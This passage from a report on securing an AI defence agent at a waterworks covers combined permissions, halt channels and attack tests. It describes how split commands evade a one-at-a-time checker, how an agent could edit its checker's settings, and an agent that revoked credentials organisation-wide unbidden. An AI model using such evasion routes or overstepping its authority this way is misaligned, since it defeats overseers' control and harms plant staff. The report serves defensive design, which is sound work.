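### Small permissions that add up

Permissions that are acceptable individually may still give the AI too much power in combination. For example, the AI could end the vendor's session, require a second login factor from the night operator and isolate one of the two operator stations. If the operator's phone battery is dead and the other station is under repair, the waterworks loses both the vendor's help and its view of the process.

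A shield that checks each action alone will miss danger that is spread across several actions. Taneja and Weber tested their own checker, which reads an AI's commands one at a time, on disguised versions of dangerous commands. It recognised all of those wrapped in another command, but none of the three that were split into steps, such as downloading a file, making it executable and then running it.

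Kang and colleagues give an example of a single permission that reaches too far. Maintenance leaves a system's clock slightly wrong, so one-time login codes that depend on it stop working. An agent detects a burst of failed logins, mistakes it for an attack and revokes credentials throughout the organisation. Nobody had limited how many accounts the agent could affect, and staff learned of the revocations only afterwards. The paper proposes alternatives such as slowing login attempts and blocking particular sources. Any automatic change to important accounts would need approval from two people.

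The shield at the waterworks could assess each proposal by the state it would produce when combined with the restrictions already in force. One rule might require that at least one operator station, one working login and one route to the dosing PLC always remain available. Another might limit the AI to three active restrictions across the site and leave the decision on a fourth to a person. These rules require a live record of active restrictions, including those that people have imposed by hand.

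Errors also accumulate as a plant promotes more actions. Taneja and Weber warn that a plant promoting 100 separate actions, each at 95% confidence, should expect about five to be wrong. That figure is close to the worst case, in which every action is at its error limit. A plant with five or six automatic actions faces much less risk than a supplier that enables a hundred by default.

### Attacks on the halt function

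An intruder can use the halt function to switch off the defence, or disable the halt function and then provoke the AI into doing damage. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to halt the AI, and halting it must reduce the AI's authority without opening new routes for an attacker.

Two channels protect better against one of these dangers than the other. Suppose that an intruder has a 5% chance of blocking each channel, and that the two are independent. The chance of blocking both is 0.25%. If the intruder has a 5% chance of seizing each channel, and either one can halt the AI, the chance of a false halt is

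1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

Requiring both channels would reverse the two results. The waterworks should probably let either channel halt the AI, because people can still defend the plant without it, but an AI that nobody can stop may keep cutting connections. One channel could be a key switch in the control room that physically disconnects the AI's command route, and the other could be a command from the security centre. After a halt, the AI should continue to monitor and advise over a connection that cannot carry commands. The halt should also raise an alarm, since it may be part of an attack.

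Automatic demotion has a similar weakness, because an intruder who interferes with the work-order data can force the AI back into approval mode just before the main attack. Demotion is still better than letting the AI act on false information, but the plant should treat an unexplained demotion as suspicious and call in another reviewer.

The shield, logs and approval system also need protection. An audit of Jarmak's approval queue found that some scripts skipped approval when a required component was missing. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent able to run commands on the same computer as their checker could edit the settings that activate the checker. The waterworks should therefore run the shield on a separate machine, give the AI no account on it, and test that no command gets through when the shield is switched off.

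*BALLAST* tested attacks on its own safeguards, with 100 trials of each. Corrupting 10% of the data used to retrain the forecasting model led to approval of an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials without extra protection. An independent check based on the water entering and leaving each tank reduced this to 12.1%. Flooding the network controller with messages made it miss its deadlines in 89.2% of trials without protection and 18.7% with it. The tests assumed that the attacker could not alter the controller's code, and the check would miss an attacker who falsified sensor readings and command records together so that the totals still agreed. Even with these protections, a capable intruder has a realistic chance of defeating a software shield. The waterworks would therefore still need the separate safety system for the chlorine dose, which has its own sensor and cannot be changed by the AI or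 the shield.
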